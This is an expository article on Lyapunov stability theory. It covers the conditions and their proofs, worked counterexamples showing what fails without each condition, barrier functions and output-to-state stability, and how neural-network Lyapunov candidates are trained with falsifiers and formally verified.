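# When a learned or scored metric can serve as a Lyapunov certificate

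## What is a Lyapunov function, and what does it prove?

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a changing system. The number is zero where the system should end up, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. Proving this for all the states in a suitable region shows that the system settles at its target from anywhere in that region, without solving for any trajectories. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a pendulum comes to rest or that a drone returns to a hover after a gust. Researchers now also train neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions. Some have begun to use the name for numbers they compute from the behaviour of language-model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and feed its output into the next call. A learned or scored number is a Lyapunov function only if it meets the same conditions.

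The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*, which he defended at the University of Moscow on 12 October 1892 (MacTutor, *Aleksandr Mikhailovich Lyapunov*). The method drew little attention for decades, until engineers during the Cold War found that it worked for aerospace guidance systems that were too nonlinear for their other tools.

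### States, dynamics and targets

The state of a system is everything about it now that affects what it does next. For a pendulum that means the angle and the angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, since a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or swinging through at full speed. The dynamics are the rule that takes the present state to the next one. In discrete time, with steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

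x(t+1) = f(x(t)),

where x is a list of n numbers and f is the rule. If a controller acts on the system, f includes the controller. Swap the controller and f becomes a different function, so a proof about the old one does not automatically carry over.

An equilibrium is a state x* with f(x*) = x*, so a system that starts there stays there. The formulas below follow the usual textbook convention of shifting the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at 0. Sometimes the goal is a whole set of states, such as any position inside a parking bay. The definitions still apply if we replace the distance to a point with the distance to the target set, as Dawson, Gao and Fan note in their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022).

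"Stable" has a weak sense and two stronger ones. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, call the equilibrium *stable* if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a starting radius δ > 0 such that

‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

A system that starts close enough stays as close as anyone cares to ask. It need not come back: a frictionless spring, nudged, oscillates forever in a small range. The equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and, for some δ, every trajectory starting within δ also tends to 0. Both halves matter, because there are systems in which every nearby trajectory eventually arrives but some make a large excursion first. *Exponentially stable* adds a speed. In the form that *Closed-Loop Finite-Time Analysis of Suboptimal Online Control* (2023) uses, adapted to a rule that does not change with time, there are constants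 d > 0 and 0 < λ < 1 with

‖x(t)‖ ≤ d ‖x(0)‖ λᵗ.

### The conditions and the proof

Take a region D around 0 and a continuous function V on it. Lyapunov's theorem in discrete time asks for

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,
- V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in D other than 0.

If all of these conditions hold, 0 is asymptotically stable. If V never increases but may stay constant (≤ in place of <), the theorem guarantees only stability. Bof and colleagues call V a Lyapunov function even in this weaker case, but proving convergence to the target requires the strict inequality or an additional argument.

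The proof has two parts. The first shows that the trajectory stays inside a ball around the target whose radius r is no larger than the tolerance ε. On the ball's surface, V has a smallest value α, which is positive. We choose a number β below α and take the sublevel set of all states where V ≤ β. The part of this set inside the ball doesn't touch the surface. A trajectory that starts in that part keeps V ≤ β, since V never rises. Because it moves continuously, it could leave the ball only by crossing the surface, where V is at least α, so it stays inside.

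A discrete system could jump over the surface, and the printed proof in Bof and colleagues omits this case. This is easy to fix because states near 0 have successors near 0. We can replace the surface with a shell too thick to cross in a single step from inside, and let α be the smallest value of V on the shell. Either way, the result is an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. V is continuous and zero at 0, so this set contains a small ball of radius δ. Any trajectory that starts in the ball stays in the set, as the definition of stability requires.

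The second part of the proof shows that the state converges to the target. Along a trajectory, V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c ≥ 0. If c were positive, the state would stay outside some small ball around 0, in a closed and bounded shell. On that shell the drop V(x) − V(f(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. Every step would then lower V by at least γ, and after more than V(x(0))/γ steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and inside the trap V can approach zero only if the state approaches 0.

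Two additional bounds are enough to prove exponential stability. If V lies between c₁‖x‖ᵖ and c₂‖x‖ᵖ for positive constants, and each step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ, then V shrinks at least as fast as (1 − κ)ᵗ, so the distance to the target also shrinks exponentially.

The theorem turns a question about trajectories over all time into a question about inequalities, as Caltech's course notes *Nonlinear Systems* (2011) put it. It does not provide a method for finding V. Converse theorems guarantee that a suitable V exists when the system is stable, but they are little practical help. For an exponentially stable system, for example, Bof and colleagues build V(x) by adding up the squared distances from the target over the next N steps from x, which requires the same trajectories that the method is meant to avoid computing. If a candidate V fails, the system may still be stable,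 because another function might work.

### An example by hand

Consider the map

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9 · (−x₂, x₁).

Each step turns the state a quarter-circle around the origin and pulls it 10% closer. From (1, 0) the first steps are:

| Step | State | x₁² + x₂² | Absolute value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.81, 0) | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | (0, −0.729) | 0.531 | 0 |
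| 4 | (0.656, 0) | 0.430 | 0.656 |

The sum of squares is a Lyapunov function because V(f(x)) = 0.81x₂² + 0.81x₁² = 0.81 V(x) for every state x in the plane. The table can't establish this, since the run from (1, 0) visits only some of those states. The equation also proves exponential stability.

The absolute value of x₁ also tends to zero in the long run, but it is not a Lyapunov function. It is zero at (0, 0.9), which is not the target, and it rises to 0.81 on the next step. This happens because x₁ is only half of the state, and on odd-numbered steps the distance from the target is all in the other half, x₂.

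Finding V is routine for linear maps like this one, x(t+1) = Ax(t), but there is no such general method for nonlinear systems. The origin of a linear map is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix A has absolute value below 1 (here they are ±0.9i). In that case, one can pick any symmetric matrix Q with xᵀQx > 0 for all non-zero x, solve AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, and use V(x) = xᵀPx.

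### Continuous time

Physical systems usually come as differential equations, ẋ = f(x), where the dot means rate of change and an equilibrium is a state with f(x*) = 0. "Falls at each step" becomes "has a negative rate of change along trajectories". By the chain rule that rate is

V̇(x) = (∂V/∂x₁) f₁(x) + … + (∂V/∂xₙ) fₙ(x).

The right-hand side depends only on the present state, so one can check its sign without solving the equation.

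Energy is the original model for V. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses the example of a pendulum with mass m, length l and friction b. Its energy, measured from the lowest point, is ½ml²θ̇² + mgl(1 − cos θ), which changes at the rate −bθ̇². Energy therefore never rises, but its rate of change is zero at the top of each swing, where the velocity is zero, so the strict condition fails. LaSalle's principle still shows that the pendulum converges, because it cannot stay at zero velocity unless it is at an equilibrium. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, instead proves asymptotic stability directly by replacing the kinetic-energy term with a more general quadratic in angle and velocity.

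The same lectures give ẋ = −x³ as an example of convergence that isn't exponential. With V = ½x², V changes at the rate −x⁴, which is negative everywhere except 0, so the origin is asymptotically stable. But the solution shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(2t), which is slower than any exponential.

### Where the guarantee holds

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. It is tempting to read it off as the region where V falls. That is a mistake, and a separate lecture with the same title as Schuster's, *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, uses this system as a warning:

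ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂

V(x) = (3/2)x₁² − x₁⁴/6 + x₁x₂ + x₂²

V̇(x) = −x₁²(1 − x₁²/3) − x₂²

x₁ can be read as an object's position and x₂ as its velocity. V is positive and decreasing everywhere in the strip where x₁ lies between −√3 and √3 (about 1.73), except at the origin. An object that starts at position 0 with velocity 10 has V = 100. V decreases continuously to about 84 by the time the object reaches √3, but the object is still moving at about 8.2. Past √3, the force −x₁ + x₁³/3 pushes outward, so the velocity never falls to zero and the object never comes back.

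The trajectory left the strip even though V was falling the whole time it was inside, because a falling V does not guarantee that a state stays in the region where V was checked. Starting in a suitable sublevel set of V does guarantee it. The smallest value of V on the edges of the strip is 2.25, so a trajectory that starts in the piece of {V < 2.25} around the origin could reach an edge only if V increased. The trajectory therefore stays in that piece, and the convergence proof applies to it. This certified region is smaller than the strip and probably smaller than the true region of attraction. Sometimes the certified region and the true region are the same. For ẋ = −x + x³ with V = ½x², for example, Tedrake gets exactly the true region, −1 < x < 1.

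In discrete time, a state can jump in a single step out of the region where V is known to fall. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) handles this by fixing a box, taking the states in it with V below some ρ, and also requiring that the next state from each one is still in the box. The resulting set is invariant and can be larger than any sublevel set that fits inside the box. The paper's small example is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) on the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, with V the sum of squares. The extra condition certifies the whole square, where sublevel sets alone certify only the unit disc. States in the box but outside the invariant set have no guarantee, even if V falls there.

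Work on learned Lyapunov functions, such as *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) and *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026), treats containment as a condition to prove separately from decrease. The survey by Dawson and colleagues states the basic theorem more loosely, with the entire domain as the region of attraction, which is true only under added conditions such as containment.

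### Barrier functions and contraction metrics

Barrier functions and contraction metrics are related to Lyapunov functions but prove different things. A barrier function proves that a system never enters a forbidden set. In Tedrake's version, it is a function B that never rises along trajectories and is positive throughout the forbidden set, so a system that starts with B negative never enters it. Any Lyapunov function gives barrier functions through its sublevel sets. In the rotating example, x₁² + x₂² − 4 proves that a state starting inside the circle of radius 2 never leaves it. A barrier function does not always give a Lyapunov function, because a system can avoid the forbidden set forever without converging to anything. A contraction metric measures the distance between neighbouring trajectories and proves that it shrinks exponentially, which is useful when the goal is to follow a moving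 reference. In the rotating example, ordinary distance works as a contraction metric because any two trajectories get 10% closer at each step.

### Score, candidate, certificate

A *score* is a number computed from behaviour observed in actual runs. Examples include an index of how far a chatbot has drifted from its instructions, a rating from a second model acting as judge, and the distance between numerical representations of two texts.

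A *candidate* is a function of the state that someone has proposed as a Lyapunov function but not yet proved to be one. Because it is defined at every state, it can fail a Lyapunov condition at a state nobody has seen. Schuster uses the word more narrowly, for a function that already meets the first two conditions and needs only a proof that it decreases.

A *certificate* is a candidate together with a proof that the conditions hold at every state in a stated region of a stated system. More data does not turn a candidate into a certificate. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve* that a neural network can meet the conditions at sampled points without meeting them everywhere in between.

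The rotating example includes a score, a candidate and a certificate. Suppose the reported readings are 1, 0.81 and 0.656. They could be the sum of squares at steps 0, 1 and 2, or the absolute value of x₁ at steps 0, 2 and 4, and as a score they are equally encouraging either way. But the state (0, 0.9) refutes the absolute value of x₁ as a candidate Lyapunov function. The sum of squares, V, is a certificate because it satisfies V(f(x)) = 0.81 V(x).

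## Which conditions must a metric meet, and what goes wrong without each?

A metric that fails to meet just one condition of Lyapunov's theorem can decrease at every step while the system never reaches its target. This can happen even in systems with one or two coordinates.

### Measuring the whole distance

Suppose each step halves the first coordinate and doubles the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁/2, 2x₂).

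With V(x) = x₁² as the candidate, each step divides V by 4. Starting from (1, 0.01), V falls to about a millionth of its initial value in ten steps, while x₂ grows from 0.01 to 10.24. A plot of V would show perfect exponential decay even though the system was moving away from its target.

The trouble is that V is zero on the whole line x₁ = 0, however far out the state is. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, excludes such functions with a lower bound,

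α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x),

where α₁ is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. With this bound, a small V forces the state to be close to the target. No such α₁ exists for x₁², because the state (0, 10) would require α₁(10) = 0. The sum x₁² + x₂² does satisfy the bound, and it exposes the problem, though not at once. From (1, 0.01) it falls for three steps, to 0.022, and rises from the fourth step on.

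Kellett also lists an upper bound, V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖), which ensures that V is small at starting points near the target. This bound usually needs no separate check, because it holds if V is continuous, zero at the target and independent of time.

### A margin on the drop

The next system has one coordinate:

f(x) = (1 + x)/2 if x > 1, and f(x) = x/2 otherwise.

Suppose f(x) = (1 + x)/2 for x above 1, and f(1) = 0.5. The function V(x) = |x| is continuous, is zero only at 0, and decreases at every step from any nonzero state. It decreases above 1 because (1 + x)/2 is less than x there. But a trajectory starting at 3 goes to 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, converging to 1 rather than 0. The limit is not an equilibrium, because f(1) = 0.5.

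The convergence proof fails because the dynamics jump at 1. The proof requires the drop in V to have a positive minimum on any closed, bounded shell around the target. In this system, the drop at 1 + s is s/2, which approaches zero as s does. Bof and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state, f(x) changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x.

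For dynamics that do jump, the repair is to demand a uniform margin:

V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ −α₃(‖x‖),

where α₃ is continuous, zero at zero and positive elsewhere. The drop itself may now be discontinuous, because α₃ has a smallest positive value on the shell and the proof can use that instead. The function |x| fails this test. The margin at 1 + s could be at most s/2 for every s > 0, so continuity would force α₃(1) down to zero. Lazar, Heemels and Teel, in *Lyapunov functions, stability and input-to-state stability subtleties for discrete-time discontinuous systems*, call the classical method "precarious" for such dynamics and likewise require a slightly stronger condition.

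Discontinuous dynamics are common in practice. Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, name two sources: model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem at each step, and event-based control, which acts only when a trigger fires. Software that branches on a threshold can also have discontinuous dynamics.

A metric whose definition changes over time needs the margin too, even if the dynamics are smooth. Suppose the state never moves, so x(t+1) = x(t), and let V(x, t) = (1 + 2⁻ᵗ)x². Starting from x = 1 at t = 0, the values of V are 2, 1.5, 1.25, .... V lies between x² and 2x² and falls at every step from every non-zero state, but only because the metric's definition changes. A margin that depends only on the distance from the target excludes this case, because the drop in V at a fixed distance shrinks to zero over time.

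### Bounded sublevel sets for global claims

A claim that the system converges from every starting state needs one more condition, usually that V grows without bound as the state moves away in any direction. Lecture notes from KTH (2011), the technical university in Stockholm, illustrate the failure with

V(x) = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂².

The first term never reaches 1, so a state can move out along the x₁ axis forever while V stays small. The notes show this with a contour plot. The following system actually does it:

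ẋ₁ = x₁ · min(2x₁²x₂² − 1, 1), ẋ₂ = −x₂.

If m denotes the minimum, V changes at the rate 2m·x₁²/(1 + x₁²)² − 2x₂². Because m is at most x₁²x₂², the first term is less than 2x₂² when x₂ is not zero. On the axis x₂ = 0, m is −1, so the rate is negative there too, except at the origin. V therefore falls at every state except the origin. But starting from (1, 1), x₁x₂ and m both stay at 1, so the solution is x₁ = eᵗ, x₂ = e⁻ᵗ. As x₁ grows exponentially, V falls from 1.5 to 1.016 at time 1 and 1.0003 at time 2, approaching 1.

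Growth without bound prevents this by keeping the sublevel sets bounded. Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* shows that if V never rises, the trajectory stays in the set where V is at most its starting value, so the trajectory is bounded if that set is. The failed example still yields a local certificate for the same reason. For any c below 1, V ≤ c implies x₁² ≤ c/(1 − c), so the set where V ≤ c is bounded and the convergence proof applies inside it.

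A metric on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 1, can support a global claim. In one coordinate, x²/(1 + x²) is below 1 at every state, and every sublevel set below 1 is bounded, which is enough for the claim to hold. The two-coordinate version fails because V can start above 1 because of its second term, and the sublevel sets there are unbounded.

### When V may stall: LaSalle's principle

Theory allows V to stop falling for a while, or even to rise, if another property of the system compensates. LaSalle's invariance principle covers functions that never rise but may stay constant. Suppose f is continuous and a trajectory remains in a closed, bounded region where V never rises. Let E be the set of states in that region where V stays constant over the next step (in continuous time, where V̇ = 0), and let M be the largest invariant set inside E. The trajectory then converges to M, so it converges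 to the target if M contains only the target.

What the principle demands in return is knowledge of the dynamics on E. Consider two linear maps:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁/2) and g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁/2, x₂).

With V = x₁² + x₂², each step of either map changes V by −¾x₁², so V stays the same when a step starts on the line x₁ = 0. Under f, a state (0, x₂) moves to (x₂, 0), which is off the line unless x₂ is zero, so M contains only the origin and every trajectory converges to it. Under g, every state (0, x₂) stays where it is, so M is the whole line. Since x₂ never changes under g, trajectories that start with nonzero x₂ do not converge to the origin. V and the formula for its change are therefore not enough to distinguish the two systems.

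The pendulum of the previous section is of the same kind as f. The principle says nothing by itself about how long convergence takes.

### Decrease over several steps

If it is enough for V to reach zero in the end, requiring it to fall at every single step may be asking too much. Aeyels and Peuteman gave a condition for discrete time under which V need only fall over each block of m steps, with m fixed in advance:

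V(x(t+m)) < V(x(t)) for every non-zero state x(t).

Summing such a V over m consecutive steps gives an ordinary Lyapunov function, W(x(t)) = V(x(t)) + … + V(x(t+m−1)). Moving one step forward replaces V(x(t)) with the smaller V(x(t+m)), so W falls at each step. The continuous-time version integrates V over a time window instead. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) builds ordinary Lyapunov functions this way.

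A weaker condition comes from Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Discrete Time Nonlinear and Switched Systems*. In the two-step version there must be a number τ ≥ 0 such that, from every non-zero state,

(V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t))) + τ(V(x(t+2)) − V(x(t))) < 0.

V may rise over one step if it falls enough over two, or rise over two if the first step falls enough. With τ = 0 this is the usual decrease condition. Their example multiplies x by 2/5 when |x| is at least 9, by 3/4 from 7 up to 9, by 3/2 from 6 up to 7, and by 1/2 below 6. Starting from 21 and taking V = |x| and τ = 1.5 gives:

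| Step | V = \|x\| | Weighted change | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | −34.65 | 65.10 |
| 1 | 8.4 | −0.525 | 30.45 |
| 2 | 6.3 | −0.63 | 29.93 |
| 3 | 9.45 | −17.01 | 29.30 |
| 4 | 3.78 | −6.14 | 12.29 |

V rises between steps 2 and 3 and is also higher at step 3 than at step 1, so it fails any test that requires a decrease over one step alone or over two steps alone. The weighted change, however, is negative at every step. The last column shows the ordinary Lyapunov function that Ahmadi and Parrilo's proof constructs, which for this V is W(x) = (1 + τ)V(x) + τV(f(x)). The change in W at each step equals the weighted change, so W always decreases.

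The benefit is a simpler search. No quadratic function meets the ordinary condition for this system, because any quadratic that is positive away from 0 rises when the state moves outward. Ahmadi and Parrilo's alternative, which does meet the ordinary condition, combines four quadratic pieces and has 10 free parameters, while |x| and τ together have two.

Their theorem as printed does not require f to be continuous. The discontinuous map that stalls at 1 satisfies the printed conditions with τ = 0, so the theorem needs either continuity or a margin. The four-region example is also discontinuous, but it has a margin because with τ = 1.5 the weighted change is always at most −0.0625|x|.

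The inequality must hold from every state, not only along recorded runs, which means evaluating the dynamics several steps ahead. The sublevel sets of V are also no longer invariant. In the run above, the state goes from 8.4 to 6.3 and then to 9.45, so it leaves the set |x| ≤ 8.4. Proving that the system never leaves some safe region therefore requires the sublevel sets of W. For systems with random steps, a decrease in the expected value of V replaces these conditions.

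### Almost Lyapunov functions

A verifier may succeed everywhere except in a few small patches. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, worked out when such patches are harmless in continuous time. They consider the band of states where V lies between two positive numbers c₁ and c₂. Call a state in the band bad if V fails to fall there at a rate faster than aV, for some chosen a > 0. V may even rise at bad states. Their theorem requires that

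- each connected piece of the bad set has volume at most ε, where ε is below a limit that depends on the system,
- the velocity f(x) is not zero anywhere in the band,
- the fastest rise of V anywhere in the band is less than ac₁.

Every trajectory that starts slightly inside the band's outer edge then stays inside that edge, and after some finite time V stays at or below c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε, where n is the number of coordinates and g and h are constants computed from V and f. The theorem guarantees that the system gets close to the target, but not that it arrives.

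The proof is geometric. The rate of change of V cannot vary abruptly between nearby states, so every state within some radius γ of a state where V rises is also bad. While the trajectory passes through states where V rises, the states within γ of its path form a tube that must fit inside the bad piece. The speed has a positive minimum, so the tube keeps getting longer, and a small piece can contain it only for a short time. V still falls slowly as the trajectory enters and leaves the piece, and if the piece is small enough, this fall outweighs any rise in between. The minimum speed is essential because without it a trajectory could stop at a bad state and stay there.

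In Liu and colleagues' example, the state spirals into the origin of the plane, but inside a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0) the inward pull weakens and then reverses. As a result, V = x₁² + x₂² rises near the disc's centre, at a rate of at most 0.0128. The state crosses the disc at a speed of about 1.6, which takes roughly 0.013 time units, so V gains at most about 0.00017. Outside the disc, V shrinks at the rate 2V, and the state still converges to the origin.

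The theorem is much more conservative than this calculation. The disc has an area of 0.00031, and the formulas permit about 0.0004. The permitted volume also shrinks as coordinates are added, because it scales with the volume of an (n−1)-dimensional ball of radius γ. In the example γ is 0.0021, and with ten coordinates and the same γ, that ball has a volume of order 10⁻²⁴. To prove convergence all the way to the target, Liu and colleagues need the bad pieces to shrink closer to the target, and they need bounds on the dynamics over the whole space.

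None of this carries over directly to discrete-time systems, because they jump between states instead of sweeping out a tube. Let f(x) = x/2 for every x except ½, and let f(½) = 1. Then V = |x| falls at every non-zero state except ½, but a system that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and ½ forever. The same cycle occurs if f is continuous, with a thin spike around ½ that reaches 1 at ½.

### Metrics computed from outputs

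In many systems we can measure only an output y = h(x), such as a sensor reading, and not the full state. A metric computed from y has the same defect as x₁² in the first example unless the output contains enough information about the rest of the state. For linear systems the relevant property is detectability, which means that the state must tend to zero if the output is zero forever. The halving and doubling system with output x₁ is not detectable, because from (0, 0.01) the output is always zero while x₂ keeps doubling.

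For nonlinear systems, Sontag and Wang proposed output-to-state stability in 1997, in a passage that *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) quotes. A system has this property if, for every start and every time t,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖y(s)‖ for s from 0 to t).

The function β grows with its first argument and decays to zero as t increases, and γ here is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, leaving the outputs to bound the state. If the outputs tend to zero, so does the state, because we can apply the bound again starting from a late time, when all the remaining outputs are small.

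For instance, let x₂(t+1) = x₂(t)/2 + x₁(t), with output x₁. Whatever rule x₁ follows, |x₂(t)| is at most 2⁻ᵗ|x₂(0)| plus twice the largest |x₁| so far. Once x₁ stays near zero, x₂ therefore decays to near zero too, which did not happen in the first example. The rotating map of the previous section also meets this condition. Its second coordinate is always 0.9 times the previous x₁, so two consecutive values of x₁ determine the state. Although |x₁| is not a Lyapunov function for that map, proving that it tends to zero would prove that the state does too.

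Checking only the case where the output is exactly zero can miss a state that grows without bound. Let x(t+1) = 2x(t) with output y = x/(1 + x²). The output is zero only at x = 0, so the system passes that check. Starting from x = 1, the first five outputs are 0.5, 0.4, 0.235, 0.123 and 0.062. After ten steps the output is below 0.001, but the state has reached 1,024. *From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back* (2026) calls a condition on zero outputs alone far too weak for nonlinear systems and favours output-to-state stability.

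Proving output-to-state stability calls for a Lyapunov-type function of the full state. In discrete time it is enough to have a V between two increasing functions of distance, as before, with

V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ −α₃(‖x‖) + σ(‖h(x)‖).

Here α₃ increases without bound, and σ is increasing with σ(0) = 0. V can rise only when the output is large enough. *Lyapunov Theory for Output-to-State Stability of Nonlinear Infinite-Dimensional Systems* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of systems whose state is a function, such as a temperature profile, output-to-state stability is equivalent to the existence of such a V in a closely related form. So justifying the use of an output in place of the state still requires a model of the state.

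Output-to-state stability also has a fixed reference point. *Measurement to Error Stability* notes that for nonlinear systems this property amounts to zero-detectability, which ties small outputs to states near the target. Telling any two trajectories apart by their outputs requires a stronger, incremental version. Systems with external inputs also need a term for the size of those inputs.

### What a failed search proves

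Converse theorems start from stability and prove that a Lyapunov function exists. Lyapunov proved the first one, for linear differential equations, and in the 1950s José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil extended the result to nonlinear ones. If f is continuous and the equation ẋ = f(x) has an asymptotically stable equilibrium, a smooth Lyapunov function exists. If f also changes with time, the stability has to be uniform, meaning that the speed of convergence does not depend on when the system starts. According to Kellett's survey, the study of converse theorems revealed that Lyapunov's conditions already implied this uniformity.

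The conditions are therefore not too strict for stable systems of this kind: some V meets all of them. But a search for it covers only the functions that someone chose to include. *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011) shows how misleading a restricted search can be. Its system is

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

The function ln(1 + x²) + y² grows without bound and decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin, so the system converges from every start. No polynomial can certify this. From (1, y₀) with large y₀, x grows to e^(y₀−1)/y₀ by the time y has fallen to 1, which is about 810 for y₀ = 10. A polynomial V that grows without bound would be only polynomially large in y₀ at the start but exponentially large there, so it must increase along the trajectory between the two points.

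Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that when a search by convex optimisation fails, the solver can return a proof that no Lyapunov function of the chosen type exists. For this system, such a proof would be correct for polynomials of any given degree, but it would not be evidence against stability.

Some failures are due to the system itself, since no function can strictly decrease along a trajectory that keeps returning to the same states. Conley's theorem makes this limit precise. But showing that an equilibrium is unstable requires a separate proof. Bof and colleagues give a theorem for this that requires a function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive at some states arbitrarily close to it, and increasing at each step from every nearby state where it is positive. In the halving and doubling system, x₂² is such a function because each step multiplies it by 4.

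## How is a neural network trained and verified as a Lyapunov function?

Training a network to be a Lyapunov function is an ordinary machine-learning problem. The training program samples some states, penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. The trained network is only a candidate. A separate program, the verifier, then has the harder task of proving that the conditions hold at all the states that training never sampled.

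### Networks and polynomials

Before neural networks, the standard way to automate the search for a Lyapunov function V was to look for a polynomial. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as 2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)², can't be negative. Choosing the coefficients of V so that both V and −V̇ are sums of squares is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably when it is small. But the problem grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree 6, the solver has to find a matrix with 10 rows for two state variables and 455 rows for twelve. The method also needs polynomial dynamics, so the sine in a pendulum's equation has to be approximated or removed by a change of variables. Rounding errors are also a problem. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) checked sum-of-squares functions for their test systems with an independent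 solver, and only the one for the inverted pendulum passed.

Some stable polynomial systems, such as ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y from the previous section, have no polynomial Lyapunov function that proves convergence from every starting state. This is a common argument for networks, but a polynomial may still work on a bounded region, so the case for networks there is mostly practical. Yarbrough and colleagues tested this system with Fossil, a tool they set up to build polynomial candidates. Fossil certified a decrease on the square from −10 to 10 in 11.6 seconds, but ran out of its one-hour limit when they widened the range of x to ±100. Their own tool, Hyperlyve, which uses piecewise-linear networks, took 8.3 seconds on the square and 19 seconds on the wider region.

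### The learner and the falsifier

Chang and colleagues use a learner to adjust V and the controller together, and a falsifier to search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. Their systems run in continuous time. V is a small network of smooth tanh units, so its rate of change V̇ exists everywhere. The controller is usually linear. The procedure has four steps.

1. Sample some states from the region of interest (500 for the pendulum). Give V random weights, and start the controller from a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for the system's linear approximation near the target.

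2. Adjust V and the controller by gradient descent to reduce the *Lyapunov risk* on the samples x₁, …, x_N:

 L = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

3. Ask a solver whether any state x in the region satisfies the *falsification constraint*:

 ‖x‖² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0)

4. If the solver returns such a state, add it to the samples and go back to step 2. If it proves that there are none, stop.

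Computer scientists call this pattern counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The counterexamples are useful training data because they come from places where the earlier samples missed a violation. Learning took 25.5 seconds and falsification 0.6 seconds for the pendulum, compared with 6,000 and 458 seconds for a two-link balancing robot with four state variables.

A Lyapunov risk of zero does not prove that V is a Lyapunov function. The function V = 0 has zero risk for every system, stable or not, because the loss penalises only negative V and positive V̇. The falsifier rejects it because V ≤ 0 everywhere. Better candidates fail between the training samples. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) add margins to the loss to discourage flat functions. Even with these margins, an ordinary network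 for the pendulum needed an average of 5.4 rounds of training and verification before the verifier found no violation.

Simulated runs cannot replace formal verification either. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for a cart that balances a pole. After the first stage of training, the simulated trajectories converged in every case, but V failed formal verification every time. These controllers may well have worked, but V did not prove it. After a second stage of training with counterexamples, V passed every time.

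Step 3 uses dReal, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution). No program can always decide this exactly for formulas that contain sines over the real numbers, so dReal allows a small numerical tolerance δ. It is *delta-complete*, meaning that it either reports that the constraint has no solution, which is always correct, or returns a state that satisfies the constraint loosened by δ. With δ = 0.01, it might return a state where V̇ is −0.005, which doesn't violate the condition that V̇ be negative. Such false alarms add some training time but cannot produce a false proof.

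### The excluded ball

The falsification constraint ignores a ball of radius √ε around the target. V and V̇ both approach zero there, so rounding errors would swamp them. As Ledesma Martin and Pauli note, a proof that leaves out such a ball does not establish asymptotic stability. Consider

ẋ = 0.0081x − x³

with V = x² and ε = 0.01, which excludes all |x| < 0.1. V changes at the rate 2x²(0.0081 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| is at least 0.1, so the falsification constraint has no solution. Yet 0 is unstable. The state moves away from it and settles at 0.09 or −0.09.

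Such a proof can still show that the state gets close to the target and stays close. Li and colleagues (2025) make this precise by excluding a small sublevel set instead of a ball. Suppose V decreases along trajectories wherever its value is between c₁ and c₂, and no trajectory with V ≤ c₂ can leave through the edge of the checked region. Then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it. Proving convergence to the target itself requires a separate argument that covers the whole excluded set, such as one using a quadratic Lyapunov function based on the linear approximation.

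The excluded ball can also hide mistakes. According to the same paper, the controllers in *Neural Lyapunov Control* do not output the right control at the target, so the target is not an equilibrium. It reports the same flaw in *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control*. At any equilibrium V̇ is zero, which violates the decrease condition. If the solver finds no violation, any equilibrium in the region must therefore lie inside the ball, where the solver does not look. The remedy is to build the right value into the controller. If φ is the controller's network and u* is the control that holds the system at its target x*, then

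u(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*

equals u* at the target whatever the weights are.

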